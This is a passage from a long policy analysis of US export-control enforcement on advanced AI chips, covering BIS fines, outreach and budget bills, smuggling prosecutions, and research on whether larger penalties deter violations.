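However, most honest mistakes do not end in a fine. BIS issues far more warning letters than fines, and a small exporter that makes one careless shipment will probably receive a letter. The greater danger is that a company repeats a mistake for years without anyone noticing, as Coastal allegedly did from 2021 to 2024. Early advice is most valuable in such cases because it would prevent every shipment after the first.

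### The bill to restore outreach

Amo and Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act, H.R. 8288, in April 2026. According to PolicySoup's *Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act* (2026), it would require:

- a plan for outreach to industry every two years
- a public conference on export controls every year
- outreach to companies before major new rules
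- fuller reporting on requests for advisory opinions and for help with classifying products

Small and medium-sized companies would get the most direct support. PolicyRisk's *Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act* lists advice on licence applications, help identifying controlled items, online and in-person training, and reviews of compliance plans. If Coastal had asked for such a review, it could have revealed that the company had no formal procedures.

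Some of this duplicates existing law. ECRA already instructs Commerce to set up a system to help Americans comply with export controls, as the sponsors note in the findings of their bill, published by the U.S. Congress. BIS could meet that general duty, at least on paper, by answering phone calls. A law that named an annual conference would make it harder for BIS not to hold one.

The requirement to consult companies before issuing major rules would be a bigger change. BIS gave one day's notice of the Affiliates Rule and put the remote access rule into force on the day it was published. Earlier discussions might have exposed practical problems, such as how an exporter should measure the computing power that a data centre sells to each customer. But they would also have alerted buyers in China, who could then have stocked up on chips or signed contracts before the rules took effect. BIS could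 reduce that risk by consulting on how a control should work without revealing when it would start.

FastDemocracy's *Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8288, the bill to help companies comply, by 39 votes to 5 on 22 April. On the same day, the committee voted 44 to 0 for the bill to raise fines. Like the other bills, H.R. 8288 will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends.

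Funding could also be an obstacle. BIS's statement on its fiscal 2027 budget request concentrates on enforcement, and Sheppard Mullin found nothing in it about guidance or outreach. If Congress ordered more outreach without funding it, BIS would have to take staff from other work, and the licensing officers best able to train exporters also decide their license applications.

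## The case that detection and consistent policy matter more than fines

Fines and guidance work best on companies that BIS can find and that have staff to train and money to lose. Someone who sets up a company to buy AI chips, sends the chips to China and then abandons the company won't follow guidance and may disappear before BIS can impose a fine. Critics who focus on this problem want BIS to get better at detecting diversion.

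Other critics object to the government's own decisions. They argue that a larger fine for supplying a Chinese chipmaker achieves less if BIS leaves similar chipmakers off the Entity List or licenses sales of chips that people were recently imprisoned for smuggling. Neither argument implies that fines should be lower, and many people make both.

### Too few investigators

The administration agrees with its critics that export enforcement needs more staff. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that BIS's enforcement officials were "overburdened", with more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked to more than double their number.

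| Enforcement unit | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The officials overseas matter most for detecting diversion, because they can visit a warehouse and check whether the goods are still there. BIS has 25 of them worldwide. The request would also add 38 positions to the licensing branch for engineers and other experts, who would help investigators determine whether an item needed a licence.

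Congress has so far approved only part of the budget growth the administration wants. BIS as a whole received about $191 million for fiscal 2025. Congress added $44 million for fiscal 2026, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted in a letter supporting a further increase. That brought the total to about $235 million. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027.

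The House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce funding bill in a party-line vote on 13 May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod*, 2026). The bill included the full $450 million for BIS (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, published on 12 November, gives BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026).

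Neither bill is law. A stopgap signed on 2 September keeps agencies at fiscal 2026 spending rates until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a senator on the appropriations committee who expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Unless Congress makes an exception for BIS, the agency probably can't begin doubling its enforcement staff before spring 2027.

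Congress can also enact a smaller budget than a committee approves. For fiscal 2026, the House committee backed the administration's request for $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate committee approved $211 million, as Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported, and BIS's final budget was much closer to the Senate's figure. This time the committees are only $36 million apart, and even the Senate's draft would raise the budget by 76%, so a large increase looks more likely.

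The administration has not always supported more funding for BIS. In March 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funding from the agency, about a tenth of its budget. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, 2 April 2025) describes protests from senators of both parties. By May, the administration was asking for a 59% budget increase, so the earlier withholding is a poor guide to its current position.

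### What has changed since the 2024 Senate report

In December 2024, staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that export control enforcement was "inadequate at every level". They had spent more than a year studying how American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. Miller & Chevalier's *Senate Committee Releases Report Assessing Commerce's Enforcement of Export Controls* summarises their main criticisms:

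- BIS's funding had barely grown since 2010, although its work had increased greatly.
- It made too few checks abroad on where goods had ended up.
- Its computer systems dated from 2006.
- It let chip companies design their own compliance programmes.
- It had never charged a company with "knowing" violations on the ground that the company was aware of a high probability of diversion.
- It had not imposed the large fines that officials had promised.

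The complaint about fines is now out of date. BIS has also acted on "knowing" violations, since Cadence admitted that it had "reason to know" who its customer was. BIS's settlements with Cadence and Applied Materials require audits, but these don't address other companies' compliance programmes.

BIS's ability to detect violations has changed less than its fines. Its funding rose by 23% in fiscal 2026, but Kessler's request for 40 more officials overseas implies that BIS still can't make enough checks abroad. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation still described the modernisation of BIS's technical systems as "long-overdue". The increase in fines since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that BIS now finds a larger share of violations.

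Even with better software, BIS would need more agents. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, written after the chip controls of October 2022, cites former officials who said the Russian and Chinese militaries could sometimes set up a shell company in days that the US government could take years to uncover. BIS analysts then worked mainly with Google searches and Excel, and CSIS estimated that modern tools could make them five to ten times as productive. But the analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than agents had time to inspect, so better software alone would have added to the backlog.

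### Policy and enforcement "drift"

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made the fullest case for consistent policy to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. He believes that export controls have worked and should be stronger. In his written statement, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he argued that "policy and enforcement drift" was undermining them.

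His first example was Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier US limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200.

Feith also criticised the slow growth of the Entity List, saying BIS was on course to add fewer names in 2026 than in any year of the past decade, even as evidence of smuggling grew. He named SMEE, China's leading maker of lithography machines (which print circuit patterns on silicon), as an obvious candidate, along with dozens of factories reported to be making restricted chips for Huawei. He also wanted the suspended Affiliates Rule reinstated.

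The Entity List determines much of what BIS can fine. If Coastal or Exyte had supplied an unlisted chipmaker instead of SMIC, the sales would usually have been legal, and a higher maximum fine would not have applied to them.

#### The Blackwell gap

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more advanced than its H200, and Trump has said that China should not have them. Since 2022, US rules had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies in China and abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded those restrictions into its AI Diffusion Rule. Feith argued that the Trump administration seems to have opened a gap in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing that rule without replacing it. Companies in China still could not buy Blackwells, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could.

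BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that such sales needed a licence. By then the gap may have been open for a year. If the sales were legal, BIS cannot fine anyone for them, however many chips Chinese companies obtained. If they were illegal, BIS would have to prove a violation against sellers who could cite BIS's announcement that it was not enforcing the rule.

Some of Feith's complaints are now weaker. He described cloud access to American chips as "unaddressed", but BIS issued its remote access rule in November. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and Singapore. These changes show that the administration can tighten policy as well as loosen it, but companies may still find it hard to plan around the rules.

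### The July hearing and the H200

On 14 July 2026, Kessler went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to ask for more enforcement money, but members of both parties questioned him about policy instead. He confirmed that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China but said exports so far were "minimal", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

The administration had set conditions for these sales in January. Exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold in the United States, the Chinese military could not use the chips, and the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that month that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation.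 A White House adviser defended the sales, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

Peters told the House in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Feith thought Beijing's reluctance might explain the delay as much as American caution, because some Chinese officials wanted their companies to use Huawei's chips.

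BIS had approved licences for about $10 billion in sales, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, in its summary of the July hearing. Far less had been delivered. The licensed sales were worth four times as much as the servers in the biggest smuggling case prosecutors have brought. If all the sales went ahead, the government's share could reach $2.5 billion, nearly eight times the penalties BIS reported for 2025.

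Shepardson and Freifeld also reported that a unit of ZTE, which BIS had fined $1 billion in 2018, was among the latest Chinese buyers to receive US approval for advanced AI chips.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in talks with China. Reuters had reported in June that Commerce was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

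The angriest exchange was with a Republican, Bill Huizenga, who asked why the May guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwells obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence for the chips should disclose the violation themselves. Smugglers are unlikely to do so, and Huizenga called the answer "unacceptable".

Rep. Young Kim (2026), another Republican, raised a different possible gap, that Chinese companies could obtain US-designed chips through the overseas subsidiaries of chip factories. She also asked about progress in getting Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. Fines on American exporters cannot stop a Dutch or Japanese company from supplying the same customer if its government allows the sale.

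### The administration's answer

The administration's legal position on the H200 is sound, because a licensed sale is not a violation and Congress gave BIS the power to decide what to license. Kessler told the committee that BIS had screened buyers, refused some purchase orders and required customers to accept inspections, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a critical account from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. He did not say whether any inspections had taken place. A smuggler's customer faces none of these checks, so a smuggled H200 carries different risks from a licensed one.

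Feith acknowledged that Blackwell chips remain barred. Kessler told Meeks that enforcing the existing Entity List was important. That is a reasonable priority for an agency with too few agents, since each new name adds more sales to police, but it doesn't explain why additions stopped altogether. BIS has sometimes used private "is-informed" letters instead, as it reportedly did for one Chinese chip factory, but those bind only the companies that receive them.

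The critics are more convincing about the effect on later cases. BIS's guidelines allow a smaller penalty if the agency would probably have granted a licence. As BIS approves more H200 sales, a company that shipped H200s without a licence can argue more plausibly that it would have received one. That argument would be weak if the customer was military and stronger if BIS had already approved the customer.

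Frequent policy reversals may also reduce what companies spend on compliance. An exporter that built a screening system for the H20 in April 2025 would have had to rethink it by July. Nobody has measured this effect, and large exporters may accept the changes as part of selling to China.

The administration's best answer is the growing number of prosecutions. Kessler cited the indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar server scheme, one of several criminal cases about AI chips since late 2025.

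### The AI chip prosecutions

| Case | Goods involved | Main charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips | Smuggling and unlawful exports, with conspiracy charges against two other men | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors announced charges against the other two that December. |
| Florida | About $3.9 million of Nvidia chips | Export violations, smuggling and money laundering | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025. |
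| Southeast Asia servers | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them sent to China in a few weeks | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026. One pleaded guilty in October and one denies the charges. |
| Thailand | Millions of dollars of chips sought | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026. |

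In the Texas case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global admitted smuggling. The Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* dates the exports and attempted exports to between October 2024 and May 2025. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China, and that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026.

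Prosecutors separately charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Both allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The administration agreed to license sales of the H200 chip only about two months after Hsu admitted exporting it.

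The Florida case involved Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never sold a home, according to the Tampa Free Press' *Fake Florida Realty Firm At Center Of $4 Million AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that it was a front for sending chips to China through Southeast Asia. One of the four defendants, Brian Raymond, owned an American distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2025). So a smuggling chain can also include an established business, which has more to lose than a shell company.

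The alleged server scheme was far larger. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors allege that they had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use, then sent many of them on to China with false paperwork. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* lists three conspiracy counts for each man, the most serious carrying up to 20 years in prison.

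Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to those conspiracies and to conspiring to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which cut ties with all three men.

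The defendants are accused of filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive inspectors, first for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and later for a visit by a Commerce official. More officials overseas would help only if they had the time and technical skill to test the equipment. The $510 million of servers had already left for China by mid-May, three months before the audit.

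The Chip Security Act, a bill that Feith supports, would rely less on warehouse visits. It would require makers of advanced chips to build in technical measures that detect diversion. If those measures could reliably show where a chip was, they might have exposed the replicas without a physical inspection.

Nobody knows what share of smuggling these cases represent. Feith cited an independent estimate that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The range is too wide to determine the share BIS catches, but even the low end suggests a trade too large for a few prosecutions a year to stop.

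Prosecutors have brought another case since the third one in the table. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes an alleged attempt to buy chips from a California hardware company and send them through Thailand. Together the cases support the administration's claim that prosecutors have become more active, although an increase in smuggling could also produce more cases.

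### Why a fine does not reach a shell company

A company that cannot pay the current maximum fine is no worse off if the maximum doubles. Hao Global illustrates this. For $160 million of chips, BIS could fine a company at most about $320 million, or $640 million under the bills before Congress. But Hao Global and Hsu took in a little over $50 million from China, and presumably spent some of it on chips.

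Fining the manufacturer would not solve this. If BIS fined a server maker whose products had reached China through a false buyer, the maker's shareholders would pay, while the buyer and brokers would keep their money and the customers in China would keep the servers. The fine could still make manufacturers check their buyers more carefully, especially when an unfamiliar company orders billions of dollars of equipment. It would help less where insiders helped deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, as prosecutors allege here.

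Prosecutors can charge the people behind a company. Hsu cannot avoid prison by closing Hao Global, and a defendant who pleads guilty may agree to testify against others. But punishments vary widely. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a man to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Seizure is the only one of these tools that keeps the chips out of China. Investigators in Operation Gatekeeper seized more than $50 million worth of them, according to Axios (2025). FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported that investigators in Florida recovered some of the goods, but others had already reached China. Agents have to find a shipment in time to seize it, so seizure also depends on the number of agents.

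A denial order deters sellers and freight firms from dealing with the person it names, because they risk penalties if they do. BIS can issue a temporary order while chips are still being shipped. Smugglers can respond by registering a new company, but an order against the owner is harder to escape than one against a company.

American agents cannot make arrests in most of the places where diversion happens, so they need other governments to act. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over illegal exports of AI servers to China, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

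## Whether larger fines deter violations

The dispute over higher fines is largely about how companies respond to them. Research on other corporate offenses gives some support to both advocates and critics, but there is little direct evidence about exporters.

### When a violation pays

The standard economic model comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and money on something else. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this gives the break-even rule used earlier. A violation pays when:

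Gain > chance of punishment × size of punishment

A company that makes an unlawful sale worth $1 million at an assumed profit of 30% earns $300,000. The largest fine is $2 million, so such sales become unprofitable on average once the chance of being fined that amount exceeds 15%. The bills in Congress would raise the limit to four times the sale's value, which would lower that threshold to 7.5%.

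If BIS settles for a quarter of the maximum, the thresholds are four times as high.

| Fine imposed | Threshold when the limit is twice the value | Threshold when the limit is four times the value |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | 15% | 7.5% |
| A quarter of the maximum | 60% | 30% |

The 30% threshold would apply only if BIS kept asking for a quarter of the limit after Congress doubled it. If BIS settled for the same dollar amounts as before, the threshold would stay at 60%.

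With these numbers, doubling the maximum fine changes the company's decision only if the chance of punishment is between 7.5% and 15%. Below that range the sale is profitable under either limit, and above it the sale loses money even under the lower one. Nobody knows the real chance, but it is presumably much higher for a listed manufacturer than for a shell company that will close within a year.

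The fixed sum makes the current limit harsher for small shipments. A company that earns $15,000 on a $50,000 shipment risks a fine of up to $374,474, so a 4% chance of the maximum fine is enough to cancel the expected profit. The bills would lower that threshold to 1.25%.

Delay benefits the violator. BIS settled with Applied Materials almost five years after the first illegal shipment. If a company discounts future costs by 8% a year, a $2 million fine five years away is equivalent to about $1.4 million today, which raises the 15% threshold to 22%.

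### Larger fines or more frequent ones

In the simple model, a 10% chance of a $2 million fine deters as well as a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, since both cost the violator $200,000 on average. But catching twice as many violators takes more agents, while collecting a larger fine costs the government almost nothing extra. Becker showed that if offenders cared only about averages, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those severely. Peters uses similar logic to argue for higher limits at an understaffed agency.

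Becker did not think that offenders generally behave this way. He noted that people with judicial experience widely believed the chance of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment does. In his model, that happens when offenders like risk. Such offenders mind a small chance of a huge fine less than a larger chance of a moderate one, while a cautious company would mind it more.

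Larger fines also fail to deter offenders who cannot pay, such as most shell companies. Becker mentioned that large fines might also fail if judges or juries are unwilling to convict.

### What the model leaves out

Besides a fine, a violator risks legal fees, lost customers, a denial order or prison for the people involved. Any of these would make a violation not worth committing at a lower chance of detection than with a fine alone.

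The model also treats a company as one person, but a sales manager may earn a bonus this year for a deal that leads to a fine five years later, paid by shareholders. By then the people responsible may have left, as they had at Applied Materials. Doubling the fine affects such employees only if it leads the company to supervise them more closely or tie their pay to compliance.

Careless violators don't weigh the gain against the punishment, so a larger fine can affect them only by getting them to spend more on compliance beforehand. But spending more doesn't always get an exporter the information it needs. Fisher-Owens, who specialises in export controls and sanctions, told Kharon that until recently a company could require its Chinese distributors to name their customers. He expected this to become harder after Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore some US sanctions.

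### What research on other corporate offences has found

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues reviewed research on laws, punishments, inspections and other official measures against corporate crime. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four concerned punishment alone.

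In ten of the studies, which compared companies at a single point in time, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18). In six studies of companies facing a combination of measures, the average was 0.114 (interval 0.01 to 0.22).

Only the second result is statistically significant, but the two are close, so the difference between them is weak evidence that combinations work better. Both effects are small. A correlation of 0.114 would explain about 1.3% of the variation in offending.

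These averages may understate the effect of punishment, because regulators tend to punish the companies that offend most. But Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker methods generally reported more deterrence, which suggests that the averages overstate the effect.

Two years later, largely the same team published *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which analyzed 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, was the only single approach that significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combined approaches significantly reduced offending more consistently. The team concluded that regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element may have a substantial effect.

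That conclusion supports calls for BIS to provide both more guidance and more checks. The evidence is still indirect, because the analysis pooled separate studies of different industries and offences. A direct test would subject some companies to inspections with advice and similar companies only to fines.

The evidence for inspections is stronger in workplace safety. The *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* cites a meta-analysis by Andersen and colleagues in which inspections lowered the odds of non-compliance by 35%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 50%. If half of workplaces had been breaking the rules, a reduction of that size would leave about 39% doing so. Export violations are harder to detect, though, because an agent has to find out where a chip went after it left the country, whereas a safety inspector can see a missing guard on a machine.

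#### Size and likelihood compared

Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, separated the two parts of Becker's formula, the likelihood and severity of punishment. They compared the wastewater that 508 large US chemical plants discharged between 1995 and 2001 with what each plant's permit allowed. They measured likelihood by how often regulators imposed penalties, and severity by the size of those penalties.

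More frequent penalties and larger ones both reduced pollution where enforcement was strong, though frequency had the greater effect. Where enforcement was weak, increasing either was associated with more pollution. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that a weak threat can undermine managers' own wish to obey the law without frightening them enough to make them comply anyway.

They also found that the frequency and size of fines reinforced each other. If exporters behave the same way, raising the maximum fines would deter fewer violations while BIS remains short of investigators. But the plants were not much like smugglers, since on average they discharged only about a third of what their permits allowed.

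Other studies differ on whether the likelihood or the size of a penalty matters more. Earnhart and Friesen note that likelihood generally has the greater effect in data on ordinary crime, while laboratory experiments have found that size does.

Stafford's study of companies that produce hazardous waste is the closest parallel to the bills in Congress. According to Shimshack and Ward (2008), she found that violations fell after the maximum penalty increased. Her result supports Peters because it concerns the legal limit. But a waste site has a fixed address that inspectors can visit, so its owner may think detection more likely than a chip broker does.

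#### Whether companies notice fines

A fine can deter other companies only if they hear about it. In *Tracking Deterrent Messages in Environmental Enforcement*, Kagan, Thornton and Gunningham interviewed the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 US facilities. When the researchers described a serious penalty that the government had recently imposed on a company in the same industry and state, only 42% of those interviewed remembered it.

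Almost a third of respondents could not guess the size of the fine. Of those who tried, 68% put it at about a tenth of the actual amount or less. Managers who underestimate fines by a factor of ten may not notice when Congress doubles the maximum.

Still, about two-thirds of the facilities reported taking some action after hearing of a fine or prison sentence elsewhere. Most of these reviewed their compliance programmes, and 32% of all facilities said they had changed equipment. But people who thought detection likely or penalties heavy were no more likely to act than the rest. Kagan and colleagues concluded that penalties mostly serve as a reminder to law-abiding companies to check their own operations, and as reassurance that competitors who cheat get caught.

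By that account, a few very large fines could be useful. Fines generally had to exceed $4 million to get wide press coverage, and those against Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch were many times larger. The interviews relied on what companies said about themselves and took place after 25 years of serious environmental enforcement. Kagan and colleagues warned that readers can learn little about deliberate evaders from their findings.

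### Evidence from sanctions and export fines

The best comparison with BIS is the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions and moved to fewer, larger fines well before BIS did. In CNAS's *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019), the political scientist Bryan Early reported that OFAC took 153 actions against companies in 2003 and seven in 2018, while the average fine rose from $22,858 to $8.2 million. He argued that large fines deter deliberate violations and draw attention to the rules, and that outreach prevents accidental violations.

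*Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work* (Early and Peterson, 2022) found that OFAC's penalties reduced US trade with sanctioned countries between 2003 and 2015. *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (Early and Peterson, 2024) also found a link between US penalties and lower trade between sanctioned countries and the rest of the world, even when the penalised company had no part in that trade.

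These are the best signs that fines affect cross-border trade. But less trade does not necessarily mean fewer violations. Official trade figures include lawful sales and miss much of what smugglers move, so some of the decline may come from honest companies giving up legal sales. Early and Peterson linked their second result to companies that do more than sanctions require. If larger BIS fines had the same effect, some exporters would stop selling permitted goods to permitted Chinese customers.

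#### Share prices

A company that violates export controls may lose market value as well as paying a fine. *An Exploratory Examination of Export Control Act Violations* (Wiggenhorn, Gleason and Sukhwani, 2014) studied 75 violations by listed companies between 1995 and 2010. Over the three days around the announcement, the companies' shares fell 1.15% more than the market's movements would predict. For a company worth $10 billion, that would be a loss of $115 million.

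The size of that effect is doubtful. Wiggenhorn and colleagues reported average declines of 0.05% for violations before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 1.28% for those after. Those two groups make up the whole sample, but their weighted average is only 0.74%. They also found no lasting loss for the companies as a whole over the next two years.

Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley (2026), in *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience*, studied 74 OFAC announcements about listed financial companies. Overall, they found no loss of market value beyond the fine. But when Americans had been searching for OFAC online more than usual, companies with larger penalties lost an additional 6.2 times the fine between nine trading days before the announcement and nine after.

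A loss on that scale would matter more than the proposed change in the law. In the earlier example, a settlement at a quarter of the current maximum made the sale unprofitable only if the chance of punishment was above 60%. If the company also lost 6.2 times the fine in market value, that threshold would drop to about 8%. But the 6.2 figure comes from only 22 penalties, all against financial companies, and the effect disappeared when public interest was low.

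### What exporters have done since fines rose

Repeat violations may suggest that fines failed to deter. ZTE broke the terms of its 2017 settlement within about a year. Among the financial companies Berkowitz and colleagues studied, 12 received more than one OFAC penalty, and HSBC and American Express received six each. But large banks handle so many payments that some violations are likely even with good controls, and a second penalty may concern conduct from before the first. Too little time has passed to tell whether fines deterred Cadence and Applied Materials.

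Spending on compliance would be an earlier sign of deterrence, but exporters seldom publish it. Carlson and Huneke (2025), in *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*, point to the history of US foreign bribery law. They say companies invested heavily in preventing bribery only after Siemens agreed to pay $1.6 billion in 2008. They give no spending figures, and both work for firms that advise companies on compliance.

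Banks spend far more on compliance than a simple reading of Becker's model would predict. Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that the average US financial company spent $11.1 million on compliance in 2022. OFAC fined ten such companies that year, an average of $3.3 million each. Averaged over all 4,136 institutions in Berkowitz and colleagues' calculation, the fines come to about $8,000 each.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the spending also covers rules against money laundering, and banks without compliance departments would presumably face many more fines. It still suggests that companies may respond strongly to rare penalties when they fear a very large one. It is unknown whether exporters of chips and machine tools respond the same way.

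Estimates of smuggling cannot yet show whether larger fines deter violations. The estimate Feith cited is a running total to the end of 2025, which is too early to reflect the Applied Materials and Bosch fines. Its range is also too wide to reveal even a halving of smuggling in the second half of 2025.

### Why rising totals do not show deterrence

The amount BIS collects in fines depends on several things at once:

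Total fines = number of violations × share punished × average fine

The table shows how the same increase in fines could follow from opposite trends in violations. The numbers are invented.

| | Violations | Share punished | Average fine | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 5% | $1 million | $50 million |
| Later year, better detection | 800 | 10% | $2 million | $160 million |
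| Later year, more violations | 1,600 | 5% | $2 million | $160 million |

Total fines more than triple in both later years, but violations fall by a fifth in one and rise by 60% in the other. A fall in fines would be just as ambiguous, since it could mean that companies had started obeying the rules or that BIS had stopped finding violations.

The totals are even less informative because BIS often fines companies years after a violation. Any effect of the recent fines on later conduct will not appear in settlements for years.

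### The data that would settle the question

BIS would need to measure violations independently of the cases it discovers. It could randomly select exports of advanced chips each year, check where the chips ended up, and publish the share that had been diverted. Checks that target suspicious buyers cannot provide this figure, because they find more violations when the targeting improves, even if the violation rate has not changed.

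If 5% of shipments were being diverted, about 900 random checks in each of two years would give BIS an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%. That is 36 checks a year for each of its 25 officials overseas. The officials would also have to test the equipment, in case smugglers had substituted replicas.

The bills before Congress would also create a natural test of deterrence, because they would raise the maximum fine by a larger factor for small transactions than for large ones. If the legal limit itself deters violations, random checks should show compliance improving more for small shipments than for large ones after the law takes effect. Small exporters may be slower to learn of the change, so BIS would need to ask companies whether they knew about it.

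BIS could compare fines with advice by offering compliance reviews to a random group of smaller exporters and sending another group a summary of recent penalties. It could then track licence applications and later violations in both groups and in a third that received neither. Companies could help by reporting confidentially how many compliance staff they employed before and after the large settlements of 2025 and 2026.

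## Whether companies gain by reporting their own violations

At least three of the five companies that BIS is known to have fined in the first half of 2026 had reported themselves: Exyte, Teledyne FLIR and Bosch. An agency with too few investigators depends on such reports, so their number matters to all three views of the fines. Larger fines would help BIS detect more violations without hiring anyone if they led more companies to report, but they could also discourage reporting and leave BIS unaware of violations it might never find alone. Guidance also affects the number of reports, because a company can only report a violation it recognises.

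### The choice a company faces

A manufacturer that discovers it shipped goods without a required licence has little to lose by reporting the violation if it is minor. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), it can send a short account, combine minor violations from the same quarter in one submission, and generally expect nothing worse than a warning letter.

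If a violation involves any aggravating factor, the company should notify BIS's Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) as soon as possible, and then has 180 days to send a full account. If it meets that deadline, BIS treats everything in the account as disclosed on the day of the first notice, including violations the company found later.

Companies that report their own violations gain mainly because disclosure halves the upper limit of the base penalty. BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor, and may bring charges where it would otherwise have sent a warning letter. This gives careless managers a reason not to look for violations, since a company can't decide to withhold what it hasn't found. But BIS also considers what managers should have known, so ignorance protects them only partly.

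A company that knows it exported a machine illegally generally can't service that machine without BIS's permission, which it can get only by telling OEE about the violation. A manufacturer with a maintenance contract may therefore have to choose between reporting the sale, abandoning the customer and breaking the law again.

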